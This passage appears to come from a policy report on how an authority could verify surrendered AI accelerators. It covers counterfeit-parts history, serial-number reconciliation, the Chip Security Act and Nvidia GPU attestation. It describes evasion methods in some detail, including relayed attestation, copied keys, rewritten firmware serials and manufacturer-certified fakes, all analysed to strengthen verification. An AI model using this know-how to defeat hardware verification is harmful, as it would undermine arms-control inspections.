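| Commerce Department survey of 387 organizations | 2005 | Incidents | 3,868 |
| Commerce Department survey of 387 organizations | 2008 | Incidents | 9,356 |
| Senate inquiry | 2009–2010 | Cases listed by selected contractors and laboratories | About 1,800 |
| GIDEP | 2009–2010 | Reports | 271 |
| GIDEP | Fiscal 2011–2015 | Reports | 526 |
| ERAI | 2011–2015 | Reports, military and commercial | Over 4,000 |
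| ERAI | 2024 | Suspect or substandard parts | 1,055 |
| ERAI | 2025 | Suspect or substandard parts | 748 |

The counts use different units. A single case in the Senate inquiry could cover thousands of chips, and ERAI includes parts that failed a test without any sign of fraud. In 2025, about 69 percent of ERAI's parts were suspected counterfeits. Even allowing for these differences, the gaps between the counts are too large to treat any of them as the number of fakes in circulation.

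The number of reports to GIDEP rose and fell with the rules and with political attention. Most of the 526 reports came in 2011 and 2012, when Congress was paying attention to the problem and contractors were checking their inventories. An amnesty that began in late 2010 also let companies report without naming the supplier. After reporting became mandatory, the number of reports fell. Contractors told GAO they were finding fewer fakes because they bought parts more carefully. This may be partly true, but GAO also found many suspect parts that were never entered in the database.

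The Defense Logistics Agency, which supplies about 90 percent of the military's repair parts, filed only nine reports of suspected counterfeits in five years. An internal military system held 268 reports of suspected counterfeits, but only 10 had clearly been entered in GIDEP. The agency usually reported a suspicious part as merely defective and called it counterfeit only after a criminal investigation, which could take five to seven years. Some contractors held back from reporting because they feared lawsuits from suppliers.

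ERAI takes reports anonymously, which may explain why it received more than seven times as many as GIDEP over the same period. A single batch of 248 counterfeit fan assemblies, which the US government reported in 2024, distorts ERAI's latest figures. Its total rose 25 percent in 2024 and fell 29 percent in 2025, but without that batch it would have fallen slightly in 2024 and by about 7 percent in 2025.

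Changes in these totals are therefore poor evidence of changes in counterfeiting. Akhoundov notes that reports fell in 2025 even though semiconductor sales grew by about 26 percent, and suggests that AI chips are harder to fake because they are complex and regulated. This is plausible for counterfeits that work. But independent distributors and test laboratories supply about 80 percent of ERAI's reports, and a repair shop that finds a plastic die in a graphics card has little reason to contact ERAI. Super Micro first appeared as a brand in ERAI's data in 2025, though Akhoundov does not describe the part.

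### What carries over to surrendered accelerators

Documents did little to protect military buyers. L-3 received one fake chip with a test report listing it as authentic. It found out the chip was fake only after another company had trouble recoating the leads and L-3 asked the manufacturer. Raytheon requires suppliers to certify their parts in writing, but its head of supply chain operations told the committee that a certificate depends on the supplier's own information and good faith.

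Sellers may not have forged paperwork as readily as they forged parts. In the case of the 18 memory chips, the test report was probably genuine, and the supplier shipped different chips afterward. For a receiving authority, this may be worse than forgery, because checking that the document is real would not reveal the substitution. A certificate is useful only if the authority can match it to the specific chips it receives.

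There is fairly good evidence that careful sourcing did more to keep out counterfeits than inspection did, though nobody seems to have compared the two directly. The Missile Defense Agency found about 1,300 counterfeit parts in seven incidents, all from unauthorized distributors. It visited 51 such distributors and judged 61 percent to be a moderate or high risk. In GIDEP's reports for 2011 to 2015, 88 percent of the named suppliers were independent distributors. Buyers tend to test parts from these sellers more closely, which could explain some of the difference. GAO reports that military policy and international standards treat buying from the manufacturer or an authorized supplier as the best way to avoid fakes.

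Underreporting is the best-supported lesson. Companies told the Senate about 1,800 cases from a period in which GIDEP received 271 reports. A surrender program could have the same problem for different reasons. An inspector might not want to cause a diplomatic dispute over one bad accelerator, or a government might wait for proof before accusing another. If each inspection site kept its suspicions to itself, a holder could try the same fake at several sites.

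A receiving authority could copy the method used by the Navy's electronics center in Crane, Indiana. The center weights each test by its reliability, adds up the results, and files a report once the total passes a threshold, so it can warn others without first proving who committed the fraud. The process usually takes a week to a month.

A chip that works may still be counterfeit, as a working A100 labeled as an H100 would be. In ERAI's data for 2025, 24 percent of suspected counterfeits had passed electrical testing and 12 percent had failed it. The rest presumably had no electrical result. The two-thirds pass rate among parts with a result probably overstates how well counterfeits perform, because ERAI does not class a part as counterfeit if an electrical failure is the only evidence against it.

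Counterfeiters also adapted to the tests. In 2009, Sharpe's company found them using a new coating that acetone could not remove, which defeated a standard check for remarking. In 2011 it found them using a way to remove markings that needed no coating, and later a method for restoring the surface of ceramic chips. If a receiving authority explained every rejection in detail, forgers would learn what to fix.

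### Where the comparison breaks down

The most effective remedy in defense procurement was to change suppliers. The Missile Defense Agency could refuse to deal with a distributor whose records looked poor. A receiving authority cannot switch suppliers, because it wants the accelerators that a particular holder has. Buying H100s from Nvidia instead would leave the holder's chips where they were. The authority has to inspect what arrives, even from a holder it distrusts, so inspection matters more than it did for the military.

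It can also afford to inspect more thoroughly. The agency's director worried about a $2 part ruining a $12 million interceptor, but few buyers would pay to examine every $2 chip fully. A $300 examination, a figure chosen only for illustration, would cost 150 times as much as the chip but about 1 percent of the price of an H100.

Holders in a surrender program are also easier to punish than counterfeit sellers, at least when they are companies or individuals, because they have a known name and address and usually other property that a court could seize. The sellers in the GAO purchases were hard to identify, and two vendors with different names gave the same payment details. The Air Force suspended a Shenzhen company in January 2012 after it had sold about 84,000 suspect parts, according to ChinaFile's *China Top Source Counterfeit US Military Electronics*, but a company like that can go back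 into business under a new name.

The procurement rules also offer a model for treating holders who unknowingly bought fakes. Contractors can avoid the cost of replacing a counterfeit if, among other conditions, they have an approved detection system and report the part within 60 days. A surrender program could likewise be more lenient with holders who report suspicious accelerators before delivery. It should not give them credit for the fakes, because a holder could then report a fake and keep a real chip in its place.

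In both the P-8A and C-27J cases, inspectors missed the counterfeit chips, but later failures exposed them. An authority that shreds accelerators soon after accepting them won't have this second chance to find fakes. It could hold some units back for another team to examine, but this would require storage and guards, and would give a dishonest insider more time to steal the chips.

The chips in these cases generally shared a part number and date code with many others. The manufacturer's records could show that a 2007 date was impossible, but not which customer had bought a particular chip. An H100 has its own serial number and may also carry a secret key, so the authority can ask the manufacturer about an individual unit. The military could not do this for most of the parts it bought.

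## Matching serial numbers to production records

The manufacturer of an accelerator should have a record of every unit it has made, which a receiving authority can compare with the serial numbers on the hardware it receives. This is the cheapest check available, and it can identify the serial numbers of accelerators that a holder has yet to surrender. However, a matching number does not prove that the hardware carrying it is the accelerator to which the manufacturer assigned that number.

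### Where the numbers are

For Nvidia's data center products, the main identifier is the board's serial number. On a plug-in card, it is on a barcode sticker near the metal bracket, according to Nvidia's *How to Locate the Serial Number of an NVIDIA GPU* (2023). On a running system, nvidia-smi, a program that works with Nvidia's driver, also displays it. Nvidia's manual for the program describes this number as unique and "immutable" and as matching the one on the board.

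The program reports two more identifiers for each graphics processing unit (GPU), such as an H100. One is a UUID, a long identifier that does not appear on any physical label. The other is a 64-bit "Per Device Identifier". The manual does not give their source, but they probably derive from a number fixed in the die, because they identify the GPU rather than the board. Someone with the real accelerator can read both in seconds, but someone who only copied labels from photographs would not know them.

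| Layer | What it carries | How easily a holder can move or change it |
|---|---|---|
| Carton | Printed serial and part numbers | Trivially, with a label printer |
| Server chassis | A sticker, and usually an electronic copy in the server | Easily: heat loosens the sticker, and service tools can often rewrite the copy |
| Board or module label | The serial number and a barcode | Easily |
| Firmware storage on the board | Almost certainly the electronic copy of the board's serial number | With some skill: the holder needs the right software, or a device that writes directly to the memory chip |
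| Package | Engraved codes for the product and production batch | With some skill: the holder has to grind off the marks and engrave new ones |
| Die | An on-die identifier | Very hard to change, but it travels with the die to another board |

Smugglers have already falsified server serial numbers. Some of Super Micro's customers copied the serial numbers of their servers and attached the copies to other servers, according to a December 2024 report by The Information, which The Edge Malaysia relayed. Business Standard's *US' commerce dept asks Nvidia to probe how chips ended up* adds that in some cases they also altered the numbers in the servers' operating system. These were server numbers rather than GPU numbers, but nvidia-smi, which reads GPU serial numbers, also runs on an operating system that the holder controls. An authority should therefore install each module in its own server,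 with its own copy of the driver. This protects against an altered operating system but not against altered firmware on the module.

Many servers from Dell, HPE and Lenovo also list GPU serial numbers through a management controller, a small separate computer inside the server. This is convenient for a first inventory, but the controller also belongs to the holder, and according to Nvidia's guide, some controllers cannot report the numbers.

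Even genuine serial numbers can repeat, because several GPUs on one board may share the board's serial number, according to Nvidia's manual. An authority that counted serial numbers could then record several accelerators as one, so it should count GPUs by UUID and use the serial number to identify the board.

### Reconciling a delivery

Before any hardware arrives, the authority gets the production record from the manufacturer and identifies the units that the holder must surrender. A useful entry would give the model, the on-die identifier, the board's serial number, the date of manufacture and the first buyer.

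Each production record has to list the die and board numbers together. If the manufacturer supplied them as two separate lists, a die moved from one accelerator to another's board would pass, because both numbers would be genuine. Nvidia can very probably supply the pairs, since both numbers can be read from a finished board when it is first tested.

When a delivery arrives, staff photograph the labels and record every visible number before they take anything apart. They then run each module and read its electronic numbers. If a module does not start, they can still read its firmware storage directly, but they usually cannot read the on-die identifier, which they need to match the die to its production record.

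The authority then looks for numbers that are not on the list, numbers that occur more than once, and layers whose identifiers don't match. An unlisted number may have been invented by a forger, recorded incorrectly, or taken from a genuine accelerator in someone else's stock. If two objects carry the same unit's number, at least one is false or mislabeled. A die mounted on a different board from the one in the record suggests a transplant, and a label that differs from the electronic serial number suggests that somebody moved the label or rewrote the firmware. The search for repeats has to cover every site and every earlier delivery, or a holder could use the same number once at each site.

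Suppose a holder owes 1,000 listed accelerators and hands in 1,000 objects. The authority finds that 970 carry distinct serial numbers from the list, 20 repeat a number it has already seen, and 10 carry unlisted numbers. The authority can close only 970 entries, so the holder still owes 30 listed units even though the object count matches.

The authority knows the serial numbers of the 30 missing chips, so it can demand them by number, and the manufacturer can watch for those numbers in warranty claims. The 10 objects with unlisted numbers may be real H100s, but they would count only toward a quota, and the authority would want to know whose they were.

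The 20 repeats also cast doubt on objects that seemed to have passed. If each repeats a different number, there are 20 pairs, and the authority cannot assume that the first object in each pair was genuine, or even that either was. If both were fake in every pair, only 950 entries should have closed and the holder would owe 50 accelerators. The authority can check which objects are genuine only if it still has both, so it should finish reconciling a delivery before it shreds any of it.

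### A copy with the right number

A careful holder would avoid these mistakes. It has the real accelerators, so it knows their serial numbers and can put each number on only one fake. Suppose 50 of the 970 objects with correct numbers are copies, and the holder has kept the 50 real units. Each copy closes an entry, so the authority still sees 970 closed entries and 30 outstanding, but the holder may now have 80 accelerators. Further checks of the lists would not reveal the other 50, so the authority has to test the objects themselves.

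Matching numbers still makes cheating harder, because each fake must carry the number of a particular accelerator that the holder is keeping. If the authority also reads the electronic numbers, a sticker on an empty board is not enough.

The fraud can also be discovered later, if someone sends the real unit for repair or connects it to a service that reports its serial number. The manufacturer may then notice that the authority has recorded the unit as destroyed. This might catch a company that sold its hidden accelerators, but a state with a secret project would keep its accelerators offline and repair them itself.

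### Gaps in the record

For most of Nvidia's accelerators, several companies hold parts of the record. Nvidia knows what it made, but companies such as Dell, Super Micro and Hewlett Packard Enterprise build the servers. These companies sell the servers to data center operators directly or through intermediaries, as Fortune's *Singapore probes potential fraud in Nvidia AI chip shipments* (2025) explains. The first buyer in Nvidia's files may therefore be a server maker. To find the operator, the authority would also need the server maker's files, and perhaps a reseller's.

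A government could order companies under its jurisdiction to hand over these files. Companies would be reluctant to give them to a foreign authority, because the files show who buys how many chips and when. As a compromise, the authority could send the manufacturer the serial numbers it has received and ask whether each one is genuine. That would expose invented numbers without revealing the customer list, but the authority would not learn which units were missing.

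The recorded buyer may also be a front. Huawei allegedly obtained more than 2 million chips from TSMC through front companies, according to *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank CSIS. In such a case, the production record would correctly identify the chip but list the front company instead of the actual holder.

Honest resale causes the same problem. An operator that sold 200 H100s two years ago still appears in the record as their first buyer. It can produce an invoice, but invoices are easy to forge, so the authority should find the chips at the new owner's site before removing them from the old owner's list.

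When a workshop makes a repair by moving a working package to another board, it creates an innocent mismatch between die and board. Nvidia can update its record when it does the repair, but independent shops in China have little reason to report theirs. A program could let holders declare repairs before delivery. It should also count dies rather than boards, since these repairs leave spare boards behind.

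Consumer cards are harder to trace. Other companies make most of the cards that use Nvidia's consumer chips, and retailers sell them to people whose names may not be in any record. In *Nvidia gpu serial numbers*, a thread on Nvidia's developer forum, one user informally checked nvidia-smi reports posted online and found that GeForce consumer cards always seemed to list their serial number as "N/A". Even if every card had a readable number, it would often identify only the shop that sold the card.

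Some makers might not join the agreement. Without Huawei, for example, the authority would have no production record for Ascend accelerators and could compare deliveries only with the holder's own declaration. Google designs its own accelerators and runs many of them in its own data centers, so it would be both the holder and the supplier of the production record. TSMC's count of the wafers it processed (the silicon discs that are cut into dies) would give a partial check on how many accelerators either kind of maker could have left out, but only for chips that TSMC made.

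### The Pentium III serial number

In 1999, Intel gave each Pentium III processor a 96-bit serial number that software could read. Intel promoted it as extra evidence of a customer's identity for online shops and banks, and as a way for companies to keep track of their computers.

Privacy groups objected that websites could use the number to track people across sites, and that users could not delete it, as they could a cookie. The Electronic Privacy Information Center and other groups called for a boycott within days of the announcement in January 1999. Intel offered a program to switch the number off, but programmers soon found ways around it. In 2000 Intel said it would leave the number out of its next generation of processors, and the Pentium 4 did not have one.

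The security researcher Bruce Schneier raised a different objection, which is more relevant to surrendered chips. A website that asked for the serial number could not tell whether the answer was real, because software on the user's computer could send back any number. Fixing a number in silicon prevents anyone from changing it on the chip, but not from replacing it on the way to the person who asked for it. Using the authority's own server to read the number reduces this problem, and certified secret keys inside the chip address it more thoroughly.

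Nvidia's accelerators have unique identifiers today without a comparable public protest, presumably because companies own most of them. A program that registered gaming cards in people's homes might revive the argument.

### Proposals for a chip registry

A production record starts to go out of date when a chip is first resold. Yonadav Shavit's 2023 paper *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* proposed tracking who owns specialized AI chips, so that inspectors could sample the chips and check what their owners had trained on them. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), by Sastry, Heim and colleagues, suggested that producers, sellers and resellers report every transfer to an international registry. The random call-ins that Avellar and Grunewald propose would also need an up-to-date list to draw from.

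A registry works best if it begins before the chips are sold. One that started in 2027 could cover new accelerators well, but it would depend heavily on owners to declare older ones honestly.

Nvidia already runs something like a partial registry. Its Fleet Intelligence service can verify the identity and location of customers' GPUs and monitors more than 100,000 of them, according to *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026). On November 30, 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require the service at neoclouds (companies whose main business is renting out AI computing) outside the US.

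Nvidia has sold millions of data center GPUs, so the service covers only a small share of them. It also depends on a small program on the customer's server that a holder could remove. The service's old logs might be more useful than its current readings. If they include both UUIDs and serial numbers, they would show which die was on which board before a surrender program gave anyone a reason to swap dies.

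### The Chip Security Act

The main US bill on tracking AI chips is the Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton and Representative Bill Huizenga introduced in May 2025 to make smuggling to China harder. As introduced, it would have let the Commerce Department record each exported chip's location and current user, in effect creating a registry of exports. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a version on March 26, 2026, a week after the Super Micro indictment, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026).

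The committee's text would give the Commerce Department up to a year to require a "chip security mechanism" for advanced chips sent abroad. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the definition, which includes periodic audits or inventories at the buyer's site. Alternatively, the chip could exchange signals with a server, and the delay would show roughly how far the chip is from the server. The department would choose, and one mechanism would be enough.

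The bill was close to passage in early December 2026. House and Senate leaders had agreed to attach it to the annual defense bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Senate Banking Committee Chairman Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose approval they needed, agreed on December 3.

Supporters of the Chip Security Act argue that the US could approve more exports if it knew where the chips were. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which backs the act, expects it to let the Commerce Department focus its limited staff on actual smuggling. The fund's *The Chip Security Act* responds to Nvidia's complaints about kill switches by quoting a clause under which the bill cannot be read as requiring them.

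The Semiconductor Industry Association opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, has since said that Nvidia's representatives told him privately, but never in writing, that Nvidia could meet the requirements. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Nvidia did not respond to a request to confirm this. Foster wants the bill to pass, but Nvidia's announcement about Fleet Intelligence less than three weeks later makes his account more believable.

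A more serious objection concerns security. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *Congress proposed Chip Security Act threatens to create new cyber vulnerabilities* warns that location features could make the chips, and the systems that depend on them, easier to attack. This worry is reasonable for new firmware or hardware, but it does not apply to audits and inventories, which add nothing to the chip.

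Rehman, a blogger with no legal training, thinks the audits would be too weak. The text specifies periodic rather than random visits, so owners could move incriminating hardware before the auditors arrived. The Super Micro case supports this criticism, because a registry built from the stickers in that warehouse would have listed thousands of replicas.

The act would help a surrender program with only part of the world's stock of chips. The committee's text covers chips that companies export or transfer within a foreign country, so it would exclude accelerators that stay in American data centers. It may also exclude chips already abroad, unless someone re-exports them or transfers them to a new owner. A mechanism that confirmed only a chip's location would not record which die belongs on which board, and the authority would need that record to recognize a transplant.

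## Secret keys inside the chip

Anyone who reads a serial number can put it on a fake. A secret key is much harder to copy, because a chip can prove that it holds the key without revealing it. Nvidia has built such keys into its data center accelerators since the H100. Cloud customers can already ask for this proof, called attestation, before they send private data to a rented accelerator. A receiving authority could ask for it before crediting a holder for a surrendered chip.

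### Signatures and certificates

Attestation relies on pairs of keys. The private key is a very large random number that stays secret, while anyone may have the public key. Whoever holds the private key can combine it with a message to produce a signature. Anyone with the public key can use it to check that the signature fits the message, but cannot use it to produce a new signature.

An H100 uses keys based on elliptic curves. If the private key is d, the public key is Q = d × G, where G is a fixed point on a curve and the multiplication means adding G to itself d times under a special rule. A computer can calculate Q from d almost instantly, but calculating d from Q would take impractically long with any publicly known method. If a faster method appeared, Nvidia could not replace the keys in chips it had already sold.

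A signature proves only that the signer holds a certain private key. A forger can make a key pair on a laptop, so the authority also needs evidence that the key belongs to an H100. A certificate provides this evidence. It is a small file containing a public key and a description of the key's owner, signed by someone the authority trusts, in this case Nvidia.

If manufacturers signed every chip's certificate with a single master key, that key would be in constant use and easier to steal. They therefore use a chain of certificates. The master key, or root, signs a certificate for another key, which signs the next certificate, and so on down to the chip. Anyone with a reliable copy of the root certificate can check the whole chain.

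### Checking an H100

Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, traced the process on an H100, partly by intercepting messages between the chip and its software. During manufacture, each die receives its own private key, stored in tiny fuses that nobody can reset. Only a small security processor on the die can read them.

Nvidia developed attestation for confidential computing, in which a server runs a customer's programs in a protected area that the server's owner cannot read or alter. The authority would therefore need a server whose main processor, from Intel or AMD, supports confidential computing. According to Nvidia's *Attestation*, the check also requires an H100 or later chip and a protected virtual machine, which is a sealed-off software computer inside the server. The authority would install the accelerator, connect it to the virtual machine and switch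 it to confidential mode.

The authority's software then collects five certificates. The accelerator supplies one for its permanent key and one for the key that will sign its report. Nvidia's driver supplies the root certificate, one for the chip model, and one for the Nvidia key that signs individual chips' certificates. A tampered driver could supply a false root, so the software uses its own copy of the root instead. The software checks the signatures, then checks an online Nvidia service for revoked certificates. Nvidia might revoke a certificate after learning that somebody had copied a chip's key.

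If the chain is valid, the software requests a report and sends the accelerator a fresh random number, called a nonce. The accelerator includes the nonce in the report before signing it, so a recording of an earlier report would contain the wrong number. Nvidia's *GPU Claims*, which lists the results the software can return, has an entry for whether the nonce in the report matches the one the software sent.

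The accelerator signs the report with a key from a second pair, which it creates by mixing its fused secret with measurements of its firmware. Its permanent key signs a certificate for the new public key. The report has 64 records, each with a short digital summary of a component such as a piece of firmware or a setting. The software compares these summaries with the values Nvidia publishes for that version.

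A mismatch does not prove fraud. Google Cloud's *Confidential VM attestation* lists a known fault in which a GPU may fail attestation because one record does not match, and the workaround starts with stopping the machine completely. A receiving authority can be more forgiving of such failures than a cloud customer, because it mainly wants to know whose key signed the report, while the customer wants to know that the firmware will protect private data. The authority should update the firmware and repeat the test before accusing anyone.

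### Which accelerators have usable keys

The H100 belongs to Nvidia's Hopper generation, the first to fully support this check. Nvidia says that the V100, from the earlier Volta generation, could authenticate its own firmware, and that the Turing and Ampere generations added encrypted firmware and other protections. These features help keep altered firmware off a chip but do not let an outsider confirm which chip it is.

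The main gap is the A100, an Ampere chip. A reply in *About SPDM and Attestation on NVIDIA GPUs apart from the H100 CC?*, a 2024 thread on Nvidia's developer forum, describes the Ampere version as a proof of concept and says support was "effectively just Hopper". But *GPU Claims* lists Ampere as a valid generation, so some A100s may support attestation, though an authority should not count on it.

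Support has since widened. Nvidia's release notes cover the H100, H200 and B200, as well as the H800 and H20, reduced versions for the Chinese market. Nvidia's post on its Blackwell generation also lists the B300 and the RTX PRO 6000, a professional graphics card. In May 2026, the software company Red Hat (2026) described support for the next generation, Rubin, as still to come.

None of these lists includes Nvidia's GeForce consumer cards, so an authority probably could not check an RTX 4090 this way. Baker and colleagues report that Huawei, Google and the British chip company Graphcore have also built or announced forms of confidential computing. An authority would need a root certificate and verification software from each company, and might not get either.

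Missing keys are less of a problem when a holder tries to pass off an old chip as a new one. An A100 marked as an H100 would fail authentication because it has no certificate for an H100's key. But if a holder owes A100s, the authority has to identify them by other means.

### What a pass proves

A pass proves that something holding a key certified by Nvidia signed the authority's random number during the test. If the key has never left its die, the die produced the signature. The report includes a unique identifier, which the authority can look up in the production record. Plastic dies, empty boards and replica servers fail because they have no key.

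A chip's secret key is weaker evidence of its model than of its identity. The H100, H200, H800 and H20 all use versions of the same die, but an H20 runs 16-bit arithmetic at only about 15 percent of an H100's speed. *GPU Claims* includes an entry for the hardware model but does not explain how finely that entry distinguishes these products, so the authority should take the exact model from the production record.

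There is even more uncertainty about the board. In *GPU authenticity*, another thread on Nvidia's forum, a buyer of second-hand H100 cards noticed that they reported the wrong product code. The cards were the PCIe version, which plugs into a slot, but the code was for the SXM5 version, a module that sits on a server baseboard. The buyer wondered whether the cards were counterfeit or refurbished.

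According to the reply, a successful check would show "to a degree of certainty" that the chip was a real H100. But if someone had moved a chip from an SXM5 module to a PCIe card and got it to work, the chip would still pass. The thread does not establish whether this had happened to the buyer's cards.

A transplanted die matters less to a surrender program than it did to the buyer, because a holder who hands in the die on the wrong board has still given up its computing power. A production record that pairs dies with boards would also reveal the mismatch.

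*GPU Claims* also has no entry for how much memory the unit has or whether all of it works. Gu and colleagues found that the H100 loads some of its control firmware into its own memory before the check, so at least part of the memory has to work. The check probably does not need most of the chip's arithmetic units, so a badly worn H100 might pass. Only timed computing tasks would show how much of the chip still worked.

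A pass also covers only one GPU, so a server with eight accelerators should produce eight valid reports with eight different identifiers.

### Relaying the question to a genuine chip

A fake can pass without a key of its own if it can communicate with a chip that has one. The fake forwards the authority's random number to a genuine H100 elsewhere, which signs the report and sends it back. The certificates are valid and the number is fresh, so the software check passes. *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (Tee and Happel, 2026) describes a similar trick in which an owner moves a chip and leaves a decoy to answer in its place.

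Checking for repeated identifiers does not stop a relay. Suppose a holder owes 1,000 H100s and delivers 1,000 fakes, each with a hidden radio. The holder still has the 1,000 real H100s, so each fake can get its answer from a different real chip. Every identifier would be on the authority's list and none would appear twice.

Attestation is vulnerable to this trick because it has to work at a distance. Cloud customers never see the machines they rent, and according to Intel's documentation for its verification service, the GPU's server can be local or remote. A receiving authority has an advantage because it can take the accelerator away from the holder and isolate it.

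The authority would test the accelerator in a metal-shielded room, using its own server and power supply and no outside network, so that a relay could not reach a distant chip. The test normally needs an internet connection to check with Nvidia for revoked certificates, but that step can wait. Staff can save the certificates and the signed report and check them later on a computer outside the room.

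Isolation depends on the authority's control of the room. A dishonest employee could hide a transmitter in the test server or leave a cable connected. Isolation is also much harder if inspectors test accelerators in the holder's data center, where the holder controls the building, the wiring and often the servers.

For such cases, researchers have proposed measuring how long the chip takes to reply. No signal travels faster than light, so if a reply arrives after time t, the chip is at most d = ct/2 away, where c is the speed of light. A reply after one millisecond puts the chip within 150 kilometers. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) explains that an inspector can narrow down the location by using several servers in known places.

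*Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) notes that a dishonest host can add delay but cannot make a signal arrive sooner than physics allows. A reply within the time limit therefore shows that the chip is near, but a late reply does not show that it is far away, since the network may be busy.

Avellar and Grunewald rate the method as highly effective for export control, where the question is usually which country a chip is in. But it reveals little while chips are in transit or in a warehouse, where surrendered accelerators would spend much of their time. It is also too coarse to detect a relay from the next building. Moving the real chip 300 meters away adds only two microseconds to the round trip, and the time an H100 needs to prepare and sign a report almost certainly varies by more than that.

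A draft at the IETF, the body that develops internet standards, would bind the GPU's report to reports from the main processor and the virtual machine. This could make it harder to pass off a report from a GPU in another machine. The binding is less useful to an authority that owns the test server, and it depends on the main processor's keys, which researchers have extracted.

### Copying the key

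If a holder could copy a chip's private key into a fake, the fake could sign the random number itself, and neither isolation nor a time limit would expose it. Researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University extracted attestation keys from fully updated Intel processors, using attacks that require physical access to a server. With these keys, they could run GPU work outside the protected area and still pass Nvidia's confidential computing checks. Intel acknowledged the research in October 2025.

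The extracted keys belonged to the main processor, not the GPU, so the result does not show that anyone can copy an H100's key. Extracting processor keys also would not directly help a holder if the authority tests the accelerators in its own server. But the result is a reason not to assume that a key is safe from the machine's owner. Intel (2025) responded that its protections still do not cover physical attacks of this type.

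Nvidia's protections have a similar limit. Tee and Happel point out that Nvidia did not design its confidential computing to resist advanced physical attacks, and they think someone with specialized laboratory equipment might be able to extract a GPU's key. Gu and colleagues think attacks that involve opening the chip are difficult and very likely to ruin it. There appears to be no public case of anyone extracting an H100's own key. Scher and Thiergart warn that existing AI chips may not be secure enough against a well-resourced state.

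The risk of ruining the chip matters a great deal in a surrender program because a holder copies a key in order to keep the accelerator. If extracting the key destroys the die, the holder has a convincing fake but no working accelerator. The holder could extract keys from dead chips instead, but this would help only under a quota, where a fake with a dead chip's key could be surrendered in place of a working H100. If the authority has a list of specific units, a copied key can stand in only for the chip it came from.

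Extracting keys in a laboratory is also slow, because every chip has a different one. A holder who wanted to keep 1,000 accelerators would need to extract 1,000 keys without damaging the dies. Each fake would also need electronics that communicate with Nvidia's driver as an H100 does.

A firmware fault could remove both obstacles. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) used firmware faults in an AMD server processor to extract a root secret with software alone. That processor is not a GPU, and the attack does not work on Nvidia's chips. But if the H100 had a comparable fault, a holder might copy the keys of thousands of working chips without damaging them.

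The record of hardware security features gives some reason to expect such faults. Baker and colleagues call it mixed at best. In 2020, for example, a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security component despite its high security certification. Baker and colleagues also note that companies can fix some firmware faults with an update but usually cannot fix hardware faults.

The usual remedies for leaked keys are updates and revocation. However, anyone who copied a key before an update still has it afterward, and revocation works only if Nvidia knows which keys leaked. If Nvidia revoked every key that might have leaked, honest holders would also fail the check, and the authority would have to identify all their accelerators another way.

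The better remedy is to combine the key with tests that a stolen key does not help a fake pass. The fake would still have to do an H100's work at an H100's speed and look like an H100 when someone removes the heat sink. Tee and Happel propose identifying GPUs by small differences in how individual chips behave, which would not require a stored key.

### Chips that cannot answer

A dead accelerator cannot sign anything, so a holder can describe any fake without a key as a broken H100. If the authority gave full credit for units that produce no signature, a dishonest holder could cheat without a relay or a stolen key.

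Some accelerators that don't respond have a working die on a faulty board. Because the key is in the die, the authority could move the package to a test board known to work and try again. This is the transplant described on Nvidia's forum, but used to recover a chip's identity instead of obscuring it. It needs skilled staff and expensive soldering equipment, and the heat could destroy a working die. It would make sense for an occasional disputed unit but not for hundreds.

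Earlier records could help show when a chip stopped working. They might come from Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence service, whose checks will serve Commerce Department audits, according to IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026). If a chip responded to a check on Monday but no longer worked when it arrived on Friday, the authority would have a reason to ask what happened in between.

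The program also needs an agreed response to failures before the first one occurs. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, a proposal for verifying AI agreements, recommends testing the system for typical false alarms. The parties would then agree on a series of increasingly intrusive investigations to determine whether a failure was due to technical error or malice. In a surrender program, this could mean repeating the check, trying another board and finally opening the package. The authority could withhold credit until the investigation ended, so that a holder would gain nothing by delivering a unit that does not respond.

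### A manufacturer that certifies false devices

Attestation replaces trust in the holder with trust in the manufacturer. A manufacturer could put a new key in a cheap chip, sign a certificate describing it as one of its best accelerators, and add it to the production record. The fake would pass every step of the check, even in a shielded room. This wouldn't require breaking the cryptography, because the signature on the false certificate would be genuine.

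This is a minor concern when a Chinese company surrenders Nvidia accelerators to American inspectors. Nvidia would have no obvious reason to help the company cheat, and the US government would want to stop it. The concern is greater when Chinese inspectors examine accelerators from American data centers, because the US government could secretly order Nvidia to certify fakes. American inspectors would face the same problem with Huawei's accelerators.

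In these cases, the holder and the manufacturer answer to the same government. That government could influence the hardware, the certificates and the production record, so the inspectors have no independent party to ask. They might treat a failed check as a sign of trouble, but a pass would show only that the government's account was consistent.

A manufacturer could also make genuine accelerators fail authentication. According to Nvidia, its attestation suite includes the services that verify reports, supply the expected firmware values and check for revoked certificates. A hostile government could pressure the company to revoke the certificates of a rival's genuine chips, then accuse the rival of handing in fakes. To guard against this, an agreement could require Nvidia to provide a signed copy of its revocation list before deliveries began and to justify any later additions.

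The same approach could limit false certificates. Before the agreement took effect, each manufacturer would give the other side a complete list of the public keys in its existing chips, and inspectors would reject any key not on the list. The manufacturer could then no longer add keys for nonexistent chips as it needed them, but it could have included some in the original list. It might also have kept copies of the private keys from the factory, and could then give a real chip's key to a fake.

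An attacker might get similar powers without the manufacturer's help. A state that stole the Nvidia key used to sign individual chips' certificates could certify as many fakes as it wanted. A fixed list of public keys would be a good defense against this, because the thief could not add to it.

2025 research on verification describes untrusted suppliers as a severe, unsolved problem. Baker and colleagues conclude that security features in current and next-generation AI chips are unlikely to be robust enough for verification between states. They warn that fixing a hardware flaw could require replacing millions of expensive chips.

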